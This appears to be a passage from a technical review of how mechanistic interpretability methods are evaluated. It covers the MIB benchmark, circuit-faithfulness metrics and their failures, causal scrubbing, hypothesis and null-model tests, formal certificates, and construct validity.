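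The shared task was a competition on MIB's private test set, and its November 2025 results are the latest considered here. Four teams submitted ten methods. In the circuit track, one team averaged the edge scores of three gradient methods and a pruning method, which raised CPR on GPT-2's indirect objects to 2.43. Another team changed how edges are chosen after scoring and got a CMD between 0.01 and 0.08 on eight of nine pairings, but 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice questions, where EAP-IG over inputs had 0.14. A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of edges. Its method had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen for the same task. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly wins and that the best one depends on the metric. The leading methods all score 0.02 or 0.03 on GPT-2's indirect objects, so these scores barely distinguish them.

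### Locating variables

MIB's other track needs a proposed algorithm for each task. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues propose that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question's options are lettered A to D and the right answer is D. In the partner question, the right answer is second and has the letter Q. Copying the position variable from the partner should make the model answer B, the base question's second letter. Copying the answer variable should make it answer Q. The score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA).

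Distributed alignment search trains its own directions for each variable, while the other methods take a ready-made set of items and train a mask that selects some of them. The items can be neurons (here, single coordinates of an activation), SAE features or principal components. The simplest baseline copies the whole activation. In the table, the first number is the average IIA over layers, and the number in brackets is the best layer's IIA. In the "Country" task, the variable is the country a city belongs to.

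| Method | Answer position (Gemma-2) | Country (Gemma-2) | Carry (Gemma-2) | Carry (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 (93) | 57 (67) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 63 (84) | 53 (65) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over SAE features | 51 (65) | 49 (56) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 49 (57) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

Distributed alignment search did best overall, but it has an advantage because it learns its features by maximising the quantity that the benchmark then measures on new examples. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer because both get the same kind of mask. SAE features did no better than neurons, and often did worse. Mueller and colleagues describe SAEs on their project page as high-variance, since they sometimes approach the best methods and sometimes the worst. This result counts against the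 hope that SAEs supply the variables researchers want to find. It doesn't show that neurons are the network's real units, because how well neurons score depends on the mask and on which variable the researchers chose to look for.

The carry variable comes from the way children learn to add. In 17 + 25, the units sum to 12, so a 1 carries to the tens. In 30 + 47, nothing carries. If the model stores the carry somewhere, copying its value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. On Gemma-2, no method scored above 44%, even in its best layer. Distributed alignment search averaged 31%, only slightly above the 29% from copying the whole activation.

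The model may have a carry variable that the methods missed, or it may add in some other way. Nikankin and colleagues support the second explanation in the title of their 2025 paper, which describes language models as solving arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". IIA is low in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them on its own. A realist would want to know which explanation is right before calling a method bad at finding carries.

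High averages also need careful interpretation. The average covers all the layers tried, including any in which the model hasn't computed the variable yet, so even a perfect method might not reach 100. Mueller and colleagues also exclude every example in which the model gets the base or partner question wrong, so IIA describes only how the model reaches correct answers. For the indirect-object task, they searched for variables in their baseline runs only in the GPT-2 small heads that belong to Wang and colleagues' published circuit. Those baseline results therefore depend on that reference circuit, although later entries may propose other heads.

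In the shared task, one team improved on distributed alignment search by adding non-linear functions. On Llama, average IIA rose from 58 to 70 for the country variable but did not improve for the carry variable (53, compared with 54). Arad and colleagues ask for more controls because flexible maps can find variables that the network doesn't have, as Sutter and colleagues had shown. The team's simpler method did about as well as its more flexible one, so the extra flexibility doesn't seem to explain the gains. This is only mildly reassuring, because both methods are more flexible than the linear one they beat.

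### The one planted circuit

MIB includes a model with a planted circuit for the indirect-object task, and it also tests GPT-2 on this task. Exact edge patching had the best CMD (the faithfulness score) of any baseline on GPT-2 but the worst AUROC on the planted model, at 0.28 compared with 0.44 for random scores. The published version of the paper has the same figures.

We can't conclude from these two numbers that CMD rewards methods for finding the wrong edges, because they come from different models and exact edge patching isn't consistently good on natural models either. Its CMD on Qwen is 0.49. Mueller and colleagues offer two reasons for its uneven results. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together.

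Neither reason fully explains an AUROC of 0.28. Scores from too few examples would be noisy, and noise should pull AUROC towards 0.5. At 0.28, edges outside the circuit tend to rank above those in it, so reversing the ranking would give 0.72. Many circuit edges may have had large negative effects, which would put them at the bottom of a list that runs from most helpful to most harmful. In that case the method would have found the right edges by the size of their effects, but the scoring would have ranked them low because of their sign. Random scores should also average 0.5, but they averaged 0.44 over three tries. This suggests that chance alone can shift AUROC by several hundredths on this model, so the differences between 0.71 and 0.78 in the table may not mean much.

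AUROC and CMD also disagree for the other methods, though less dramatically. EAP-IG over inputs and information flow routes both have an AUROC of 0.71, but their CMDs on GPT-2 are 0.03 and 0.42. When all ten baselines with both scores, including one with a third type of ablation, are ranked from best to worst on AUROC and on GPT-2 CMD, the correlation between the rankings is about zero. It rises to roughly 0.35 without exact edge patching. With so few methods and so many ties, this is weak evidence that the two rankings are unrelated, but it doesn't support the assumption that a method with a low CMD on a language model finds the right edges.

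A better test would compute both scores on the planted model. If a method got a low CMD and a low AUROC there, differences between models couldn't explain the mismatch, and the circuits would be faithful without containing the right edges. Arad and colleagues report no scores on the planted model for the new circuit methods in the shared task, so this comparison doesn't cover the current leaders.

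### Ablations, samples and selection rules

Several choices affect a faithfulness score before anyone compares two methods, and the best known is the choice of ablation. Geng and colleagues cite *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) for the finding that ablation choices change faithfulness measurements. The ablation affects both the zero point of f and the circuit's own performance.

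MIB fixes the ablation used for scoring, but a method can use a different one when searching for a circuit. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 when it searches with values from a partner sentence and 0.29 when it searches with averages. With "optimal" ablation, which replaces a signal with a constant trained to do as little harm as possible, CMD is 0.30. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the partner-sentence search most closely resembles the test. They add that the partner sentence isolates the relevant distinction more precisely. On the planted model, where the test is whether the edges are right, the partner-sentence search does worst, scoring 0.73 against 0.78 for averages and 0.77 for optimal ablation. These differences are small, but they suggest that much of the tenfold gap in CMD comes from searching with the same kind of ablation as the test.

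The sample of sentences also matters. One of the shared-task teams observed that EAP-IG can give an edge a positive score on one sample from a task and a negative score on another. The sign determines whether the edge appears to help or hinder the task, so a researcher who used only one sample might get its role backwards. The team therefore drew many samples from the training data with replacement (a bootstrap) and kept only the edges whose sign stayed the same. Arad and colleagues suggest that this works by removing components with strong but inconsistent effects. Those components may still be part of how the network handles particular sentences, so a circuit without them can be closer to the network's average behaviour but further from its behaviour on some inputs.

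Geng and colleagues ran four discovery methods 30 times each on the indirect-object task, with 100 prompts per run, and asked for a circuit of 963 edges each time. Every method returned 30 different circuits. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single edge, so this doesn't show that the mechanism is unstable, but a single run gives only one of many circuits that the method could have returned.

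Finally, a researcher has to turn the list of edge scores into a circuit, whether by keeping the edges with the highest scores, keeping those with the largest effects in either direction, or building the circuit step by step. The team that used the bootstrap also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the most helpful edges and filled the rest by size of effect. It then treated the selection as an optimisation problem instead of adding edges greedily. These changes to edge selection alone gave the team some of the best CMD scores in the competition. A leaderboard rank therefore reflects the whole procedure, and it may be hard to tell which part was responsible.

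### When the worse circuit scores higher

In the most detailed study of whether these scores help researchers choose the better circuit, Geng and colleagues asked what happens when a researcher already has two circuits of equal size and picks the one with the better faithfulness score. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks with published circuits: identifying an indirect object, completing a range of years with a later year, completing Python documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym.

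They measured two things for every circuit:

- *Faithfulness, F.* On 100 prompts, they compared the probabilities that the circuit and the intact network give to the possible outputs. They used KL divergence, so closer probabilities mean a higher F.
- *Held-out behaviour, Q.* On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact network, including its mistakes. For the year task they counted how often the circuit's answer was a later year.

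Q was always measured with resampling, which replaces each excluded signal with its value on another prompt. F was measured with resampling, and also with each excluded signal replaced by its average or by zero. A pair of circuits is misranked if the circuit with the lower Q gets the higher F.

Geng and colleagues first made candidates by hand, swapping some components of a reference circuit for an equal number from outside it. With resampling for both measures, F misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of candidates on the four published tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the InterpBench models. A bad search can't explain these errors, because no discovery method was involved. The error rate also depended heavily on the ablation. On the year task, it rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when zeros replaced the excluded signals, and in the misranked pairs the circuit with the better score had a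 Q that was 25.5 points lower on average. Zeros did better than averages when candidates were compared with the published indirect-object circuit, where F misranked 3.9% of the pairs with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

They then ran four discovery methods, including one that learns a mask over edges, and compared circuits that came from the same method. These are the results for the published tasks with resampling:

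| Discovery method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Learned edge mask | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

F is informative, because a coin toss would misrank about half of the untied pairs. The losses are also small. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three different replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 1.1 points is about 3 answers in 300. Their counts include reversals however small the gap, and F and Q come from different prompts, so some of the reversals may be sampling error. EAP-IG's high reversal rate may be partly due to how well its circuits perform. On the year task they averaged a Q of 99.7%, which leaves little room for them to differ.

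Some disagreement would arise even if the ablation were faultless, because F compares probabilities and Q compares answers. Suppose the network gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a divergence of only 0.0008 but the wrong answer, while one that gives them 90% and 10% has the right answer but a divergence of 0.49. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested versions of F based on logit differences and probability differences. When they pooled the four methods, the rates for discovered circuits were 16.4% and 17.6%, similar to the 18.0% for KL divergence.

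Reversals with large losses are more worrying. In 333 of the 2,879 reversals among hand-made candidates on the published tasks, the loss was at least 5 points of Q, even with resampling. A researcher who used faithfulness to choose between the circuits in one of these reversals would get a noticeably worse one.

### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals partly to "context distortion". Ablating everything outside a circuit also gives the components inside it inputs they would never receive in the intact network. One circuit may perform better on these inputs than another without capturing the network's usual computation any better. Even resampling can cause this, since a signal that is normal for one prompt may be disruptive in another.

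To test the explanation, they chose 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points and a reversal that persisted on both sets of prompts. Half came from the published tasks and half from InterpBench, and 50 involved resampling. For each pair, they:

1. Recorded the intact network's signals on each prompt.
2. Picked some of the components at random and, wherever a circuit excluded connections into them, supplied the recorded signals instead of the replacements.
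3. Computed F again for both circuits, without changing which edges belonged to them.
4. Repeated this with up to ten random choices at each of five levels, from 80% of the eligible components down to 5%.
5. Checked successful choices on the held-out prompts.

In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one choice corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, a choice at the 5% level was enough, which typically meant restoring the inputs of a single component. So the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few signals from outside them.

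This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to these reversals. It is weaker evidence about how common the problem is, because Geng and colleagues selected the pairs and had up to 50 attempts at each. It would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. If that happened nearly as often, the experiment would mainly show that close rankings are easy to disturb. Geng and colleagues also note that restored signals may contain information the circuit couldn't have computed itself, so they present restoration as a diagnosis, not as a better score.

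A deeper limitation is that Q is also an intervention score. It measures how a circuit behaves when resampled signals replace everything else, so it has the same context distortion described in the study. When F uses zeros and Q uses resampling, a high misranking rate shows that the two ablations rank circuits differently, and calling one of the circuits "worse" assumes that the resampling ranking is correct. The comparisons that use resampling for both avoid this problem, so their range of 13.2% to 24.4% is more informative than the higher rates found when F uses averages or zeros.

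The InterpBench models show that a higher Q does not necessarily mean a more accurate account of the mechanism. The average Q of EAP-IG's circuits was higher than the planted circuit's on nine of the ten models and equal on the tenth. On one model, EAP-IG's circuits averaged 100% and the planted circuit averaged 97.8%. The planted circuit is the mechanism that the designers trained into the model, so no other circuit could be a more accurate account of it.

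A less paradoxical explanation is that a discovered circuit could include the important edges as well as others that help it survive the ablation. To run the planted circuits in their edge-based test, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of each planted component, which in one model turned 30 listed edges into 587. A discovered circuit of the same size would have room for extra edges, and these could raise Q without identifying any more of the mechanism. Geng and colleagues note that a circuit can match the network's outputs without being the actual mechanism, so they have shown that the ranking fails with respect to behaviour.

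### What follows from a high score

Suppose a circuit has f = 1 on MIB's private test sentences. By definition, when values from the partner sentences replace everything outside the circuit, the average logit difference on the test sentences is the same as the full network's. The circuit and the network can still differ on individual sentences. If the network's logit differences on two sentences are 3 and 3, and the circuit's are 5 and 1, the averages are equal and f is still 1. A low CMD is even weaker evidence about any one circuit, because it combines results from circuits of many sizes and gives the small ones little weight.

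A high f suggests that the circuit will behave similarly on other sentences of the same kind. MIB provides some direct evidence for this on the indirect-object task, since the private sentences use new names and objects. A high f also suggests that the selected edges matter to the intact network, because a random selection of the same size would do much worse. Both conclusions are stronger if the score stays high with another ablation and if circuits from other samples do equally well. Geng and colleagues' results are a reason to check this before preferring one circuit to another because of a small difference in f.

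How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who plans to strip a network down to one task may need what the faithfulness score f measures, as long as the stripped-down network uses the same replacement signals as the test. Someone who wants to predict how changing one head affects the intact network needs a different measurement, which they could get by changing that head and comparing the result with the prediction.

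For a realist, a high faithfulness score does not settle whether the circuit contains the network's mechanism. The score could also be high because the circuit contains one of several redundant pathways, or because its components happen to work well with the replacement signals. It also does not show what the components compute. In MIB's circuit track, only the AUROC on the planted model compares the selected edges with a known mechanism, and it covers one small model.

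## Tests that a mechanistic claim could fail

A faithfulness score can't count against a claim until someone decides what score would be too low. Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a theory gains support by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Observations that fit a theory are weak evidence for it, because people who look for confirmation can usually find some. This suggests a standard for interpretability that we can call falsifiable validation. A claim about a mechanism gains support when it survives a test it could have failed and the researcher said beforehand what would count as failure.

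Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain attention head copies names. Before running the experiment, they could predict, for example, that patching in the head's output from a sentence about Alice will raise the logit of "Alice" in at least 90% of new sentences. If it does so in only 60%, the claim has failed. If they patch first and then describe whatever happens, no result could count against the claim.

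### What a failed test refutes

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the equipment and the procedure, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong.

Ablation is a good example. If performance stays the same when a researcher ablates a head, the head may play no part in the task, or a backup head may have taken over. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that neither a drop in performance nor the absence of one speaks for itself, and recommends three checks:

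- *The code has to remove the right thing.* An attention layer mixes its heads' outputs together, so zeroing part of the result after the mixing removes a bit of every head.
- *The score needs room to move.* If a model is already close to guessing, ablation can't make it much worse.
- *The head needs comparable controls, on data that played no part in choosing it.* The head with the largest effect out of 144 will look impressive partly by luck.

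Testing is still useful despite Duhem's point, because researchers can test the other assumptions separately. They can repeat the experiment with a different ablation, or run it on a model with a planted mechanism. If a claim fails under every reasonable ablation, the choice of ablation probably isn't the reason.

### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns a hypothesis into many predictions about which activations can replace each other. For instance, if a unit only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation on 10 with its activation on 4 should not hurt the model's performance.

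Redwood, an AI safety organisation, illustrates the method with a network that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, unit A checks whether the first number is above 3, unit B does the same for the second, and unit D checks whether either condition holds. The third number and unit C don't matter. The test goes like this:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and work backwards from the output.
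2. For each unit in the hypothesis, pick a random input on which the hypothesis gives that unit the same value. For A, (8, 0, 4) would do, because 8 is also above 3.
3. Compute the unit's activation from that input, making further swaps of the same kind among the units that feed into it.
4. Replace everything that supposedly doesn't matter with its value on a random input.
5. Repeat this many times and compare the average performance with the original network's.

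If performance falls, some of the swapped activations probably carried information that the hypothesis left out. Redwood uses activations from other inputs, rather than zeros or averages, because the hypothesis is only that a part carries no relevant information, not that the network would work with that part deleted.

A more detailed mechanistic account makes more predictions, so it has more chances to fail. Redwood tested an account of a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two heads were supposed to check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equally many of each kind, and a third that no parenthesis closes before it opens. On a scale where 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels, the account scored 88% when it specified where the first two heads get their information, 84% when it specified this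 for the third, and 72% when it specified this for all three.

Redwood also tested a popular account of "induction", in which a model that has seen "Dursley" completes a later "Durs" with "ley". The simple version kept only 35% of the performance, which showed that it was a poor account. After Redwood allowed information to flow along several more paths, the figure rose to 86%. Because Redwood had revised the account in response to earlier results, the 86% is weaker support than it would have been for a hypothesis fixed in advance.

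It also isn't clear whether 72% or 86% is a pass. One author later commented that they had thought they knew how to interpret these numbers but were "pretty confused". A low score may also be partly due to the test itself, since a single run of the parentheses experiment could combine activations from 51 different inputs.

False hypotheses can also get good scores. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't tell a detector of one from a detector of the other. An account that leaves out heads that work against the right answer may look complete, because scrubbing those heads improves performance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction. Causal scrubbing also takes a lot of computation, because every path through the network must be computed separately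 and, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes, the number of paths grows exponentially.

### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, did set cut-offs. They wrote down what an ideal circuit would be like and turned this into three strict tests:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full network should outscore each other about equally often. A circuit fails if there is significant evidence that it wins on fewer than 40% or more than 60% of examples.
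- *Independence.* After someone removes the circuit, the scores of what is left should be statistically unrelated to the full network's scores. A relationship means that some relevant information remains outside the circuit.
- *Minimality.* Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing edges from those. A circuit fails if there is significant evidence that one of its own edges matters more than no more than 90% of these additions.

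They applied the tests to six circuits, two of them compiled with Tracr:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting (Tracr) | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a sequence (Tracr) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (small transformer) | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation (small transformer) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
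| Later year (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |

The Tracr results show that a circuit can pass the tests when it is correct by construction. None of the circuits from trained networks passed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the year-task circuit and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit without making either less faithful.

The equivalence test is very strict about consistent differences, even ones hardly anyone would care about. If a circuit's logit difference were 0.01 lower than the network's on every sentence, the circuit would lose every comparison and fail. But all three tests are also lenient, because a circuit passes unless the test finds significant evidence against it. With too few examples, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests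 miss a real fault.

They also ran two easier tests, which compare a circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show, at the 5% level, that it is more faithful than 90% of random circuits. The indirect-object and year circuits did this even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's edges, and the other two trained circuits did it when the random circuits had 30%. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, though they fall short of the ideal.

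The other easy test is whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four trained circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network. But on the indirect-object and year tasks, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit when Shi and colleagues used values from a partner sentence as replacements. The effect disappeared when they used zeros, so it seems to come from the replacement values rather than the circuits.

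### Running the method on a random network

A null model tests the method itself. Researchers run the whole analysis on a system that lacks the mechanism, such as a network with random weights, and see whether they still get an explanation. Sutter and colleagues found perfect alignments with untrained models, so the method they used failed this kind of test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the problem using BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights. On 300 film reviews, some of the model's activation patterns correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The correlations are easy to dismiss because the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss and suggests that chance is the wrong baseline.

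The paper therefore proposes a Monte Carlo test. Run the method on the trained network and on B random ones, then compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to get a p-value as low as 1/21, or about 0.048. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be like one more random draw. Each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained network would do so by chance only once in 21 times.

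Twenty draws are barely enough, however. If a single random network does as well as the trained one, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. Testing twelve layers with the usual correction for multiple comparisons requires p to be at most 0.05/12 for each layer, which takes at least 239 draws.

Using 100 random networks, the same paper tested three kinds of probe:

- *Sentiment.* Probes on trained BERT did much better than guessing in every layer, but in no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random BERT.
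- *Parts of speech.* Only the middle layers were significantly better than their random counterparts.
- *Geography.* From the names of places, probes on a small Pythia model predicted latitude and longitude. The word embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model first assigns to words, already accounted for about 45% of the variance. After random layers this fell to 38%. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, though the improvement over the embeddings was slight.

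BERT may still encode sentiment, but the sentiment result shows that a successful probe isn't enough to conclude that BERT *learned to compute* it. Words like "awful" are informative by themselves, and some of that information remains after passing through random layers. The geography test kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers, so it measured what those layers add. A researcher should choose a null model that lacks exactly the property being claimed.

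SAEs have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with trained and random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used the explanation to judge whether the right words were marked in new text. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random weights. The scores were close to chance when the researchers replaced each word's embedding with new random noise at each occurrence.

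Features in random models mostly responded to one or a few particular words at every layer, while features in trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. An explanation such as "this feature responds to the word 'river'" may therefore be correct in a random network. So a high score can support a claim about what a feature responds to, but it is poor evidence that the network learned anything complex. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in the smallest models, so the test doesn't fail everywhere.

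*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained language model and randomised part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). If a score measures whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, an SAE that couldn't learn them should score much lower. The partly randomised SAEs scored about the same as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and editing a fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

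These results reflect badly on the scores, but not every restricted SAE was close to random. In one version, the dictionary items could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. An item can then still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting point, which leaves room for quite a lot of learning, so versions with completely frozen parts are better null models.

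### Predictions fixed in advance

A random network can show that a method is too generous, but a specific mechanism needs a prediction of its own. In 2026, Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. *Predict.* Derive a prediction from the mechanism, register the criterion, and only then generate the networks to test it on.
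2. *Intervene.* Change the proposed mechanism in the network, with controls, and measure how the effect grows with the size of the change.
3. *Validate.* Check the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tested a mechanistic claim on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. The proposed mechanism involved parts of the network's internal state that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and the predictions covered 92.0% of the actual cases. All 393 interventions on the mechanism broke it as expected, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

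Thirteen of the 15 hypotheses that Bugaud considered failed their preset thresholds. This is perhaps the most reassuring figure, because it shows that the procedure can reject a claim. However, Bugaud tried the procedure on only one mechanism in simple networks, and the results would equally support a rival mechanism that made the same predictions.

A threshold set in advance tests a claim only if the claim could miss it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds for an account of a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. The thresholds covered the network's outputs, its weights, and the predicted effects of patching and of ablation. McCann then built the account from the trained network's weights, so the weights were bound to match. The predicted effects came from a formula that is mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured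 ones, apart from rounding. Only the output test could fail, and it did, with an error 1.74 times the permitted maximum.

McCann acknowledges this and also applied the account to networks trained from other random seeds. There the other three tests could fail too, and did. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.69, below the threshold of 0.99. McCann then hypothesized that the networks store similar information in rotated coordinates. Because this hypothesis came after the failures, it needed new evidence. McCann found some in nine Pythia models, where a rotation let an SAE from one model reconstruct another's activations almost as well as its own.

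Pragmatists can also test an interpretability tool by checking whether people or AI agents who have it predict a model's behaviour on new inputs better than those who don't. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents who only read the transcript. Duhem's caution applies here too, since the agents may have used good tools badly, but anyone who claims that such a tool helps with this kind of prediction still has to explain the result.

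### Proofs and certificates

Tests on samples cannot establish what happens on other inputs. A mathematical guarantee can cover every case in a stated domain, but it doesn't cover cases outside that domain.

One kind of guarantee uses a mechanistic account to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Running a small network on every input also proves its accuracy, but requires no understanding of how it works. A proof based on a mechanism replaces most of those runs with an argument. If the account implies that the right answer's logit exceeds every other by at least 2, and the unexplained parts of the weights can reduce this lead by at most 1.5, the network must be right. If the unexplained parts could reduce the lead by 2.5, the proof would fail, even if the network always gave the right answer.

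Wu and colleagues' proofs for group multiplication are of this kind, and for shuffles of five objects they cover all 14,400 pairs of inputs. A tight bound is good evidence that the account captures what matters for accuracy on that domain, but it doesn't rule out another account that gives an equally tight bound. Language models also can't be checked on every input, because nobody can list all the texts they might receive.

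Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit stays close to the full network. They put the two side by side and use verification software to look for any case in which their outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance δ. There are two such guarantees:

- *Input robustness* covers every input within a chosen distance of certain reference inputs, for example every slight alteration of some photographs. The signals outside the circuit have fixed replacement values.
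- *Patching robustness* covers only the reference inputs themselves, but allows the signals outside the circuit to take any values that the network could produce on inputs from a chosen region.

Hadad and colleagues report that, in tests on image models, tiny changes to the input can break circuits found by sampling alone. Their certificates rule out such failures within the chosen region of inputs, but a photograph of a different subject may well lie outside that region.

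Several circuits can earn the same certificate. In one of their examples, a network has six parts and outputs the exclusive-or of all six (1 if an odd number of them are 1). For two input bits, the parts compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The repeated parts cancel, so the network outputs x₂. The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} also output exactly x₂ on all four inputs, yet they share no parts. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is exact too, and removing any one part breaks it, so it would pass a test that removes one part at a time. But v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other, so removing both leaves the output unchanged.

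Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify something else, the stability of a search when the examples change. They run a discovery method many times, each time deleting every example with probability p. A component gets a certificate if it ends up in the circuit, or outside it, in more than a share τ of the runs. The decision then holds for any data set within r insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original, where

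r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula works because the change can't affect a run that deletes all r changed examples, which happens with probability pʳ. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5, and 0.9⁵ is about 0.59, so changing five examples can affect at most 41% of the runs. A component that was in the circuit in over 95% of runs will still be there in over 54%, so the majority can't flip. Because researchers estimate these shares from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

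Anani and colleagues report that their circuits used up to 80% fewer edges on language tasks with equal or better accuracy. The certificate covers only the stability of one discovery method on data sets close to the original. It does not show that a circuit is correct, since a method that always returned the same wrong head would also be stable.

### Two circuits and a stronger test

In the earlier two-unit network, the output is 1 if either unit is on. Unit a still copies the input x, but unit b is now a backup that turns on only if x is 1 and a is off.

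A researcher tests each of the circuits {a} and {b} by setting the other unit to 0. With b at 0, the output equals a, which equals x. With a at 0, the backup, b, turns on whenever x is 1, so the output again equals x, and both circuits have perfect faithfulness.

Now the researcher replaces the excluded unit with its value on another input, x′, and decides beforehand to reject a circuit that gets any combination wrong:

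| x | x′ | Network's output on x | {a}, with b taken from x′ | {b}, with a taken from x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit {b} fails in the second row, where the value of a from the other input turns the output on. The circuit {a} passes every time, because b is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Both results are correct about how the network normally gets its answer.

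But {a, b} passes the same test, because it leaves nothing out. If the claim also covers what happens after damage, a further test eliminates {a}. When x is 1 and the researcher turns off a, {a} predicts an output of 0, but the backup keeps the network's output at 1.

Even {a, b} allows more than one account of what b computes. For example, b might turn on when x is 1 and a is off, or it might turn on whenever x and a differ. These accounts disagree only when x is 0 and an experimenter has forced a on, and in that case the output is 1 regardless of b. An experiment that sets x and a and measures only the output therefore can't distinguish them, but reading b's activation in that case could. The tests in this example had good reason to eliminate the accounts they did, but they didn't prove that the remaining account was the only one possible.

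## What a benchmark can claim

Tests like these examine one account of one network, while a benchmark scores a method across several tasks and networks. A researcher might use the same score to write that EAP-IG "has a low CMD on GPT-2" or that it "finds the circuit GPT-2 uses". If the score was calculated correctly, the first claim is true, but the second may still be false.

### Construct validity

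Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence tests. A test can give consistent results and still measure reading speed more than reasoning. It has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper about testing AI agents, lists several kinds of evidence for this, which we can apply to interpretability scores:

- *Content validity* is about coverage. MIB's circuit track scores which components a method selects, but no account of what they do, so it covers only part of a mechanistic description.
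- *Criterion validity* is agreement with an external standard. MIB's planted circuit is such a standard, for one small model.
- *Convergent evidence* is agreement with other measures of the same thing. A method that finds the right edges should do well on both CMD and AUROC, but the two rankings of MIB's methods were almost unrelated (though the scores come from different models).
- *Discriminant evidence* shows that a score doesn't track things it isn't supposed to measure. IIA with flexible alignment maps fails here, as its perfect scores on untrained models showed.

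Language model benchmarks have this problem too. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 of these benchmarks and found patterns that undermine the validity of claims based on their results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same fault as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. It distinguishes this fault from noisy estimates, a class of explanations in which none fits well, and cases where several explanations fit equally well. More test sentences will reduce the noise, but the benchmark will still measure faithfulness rather than truth.

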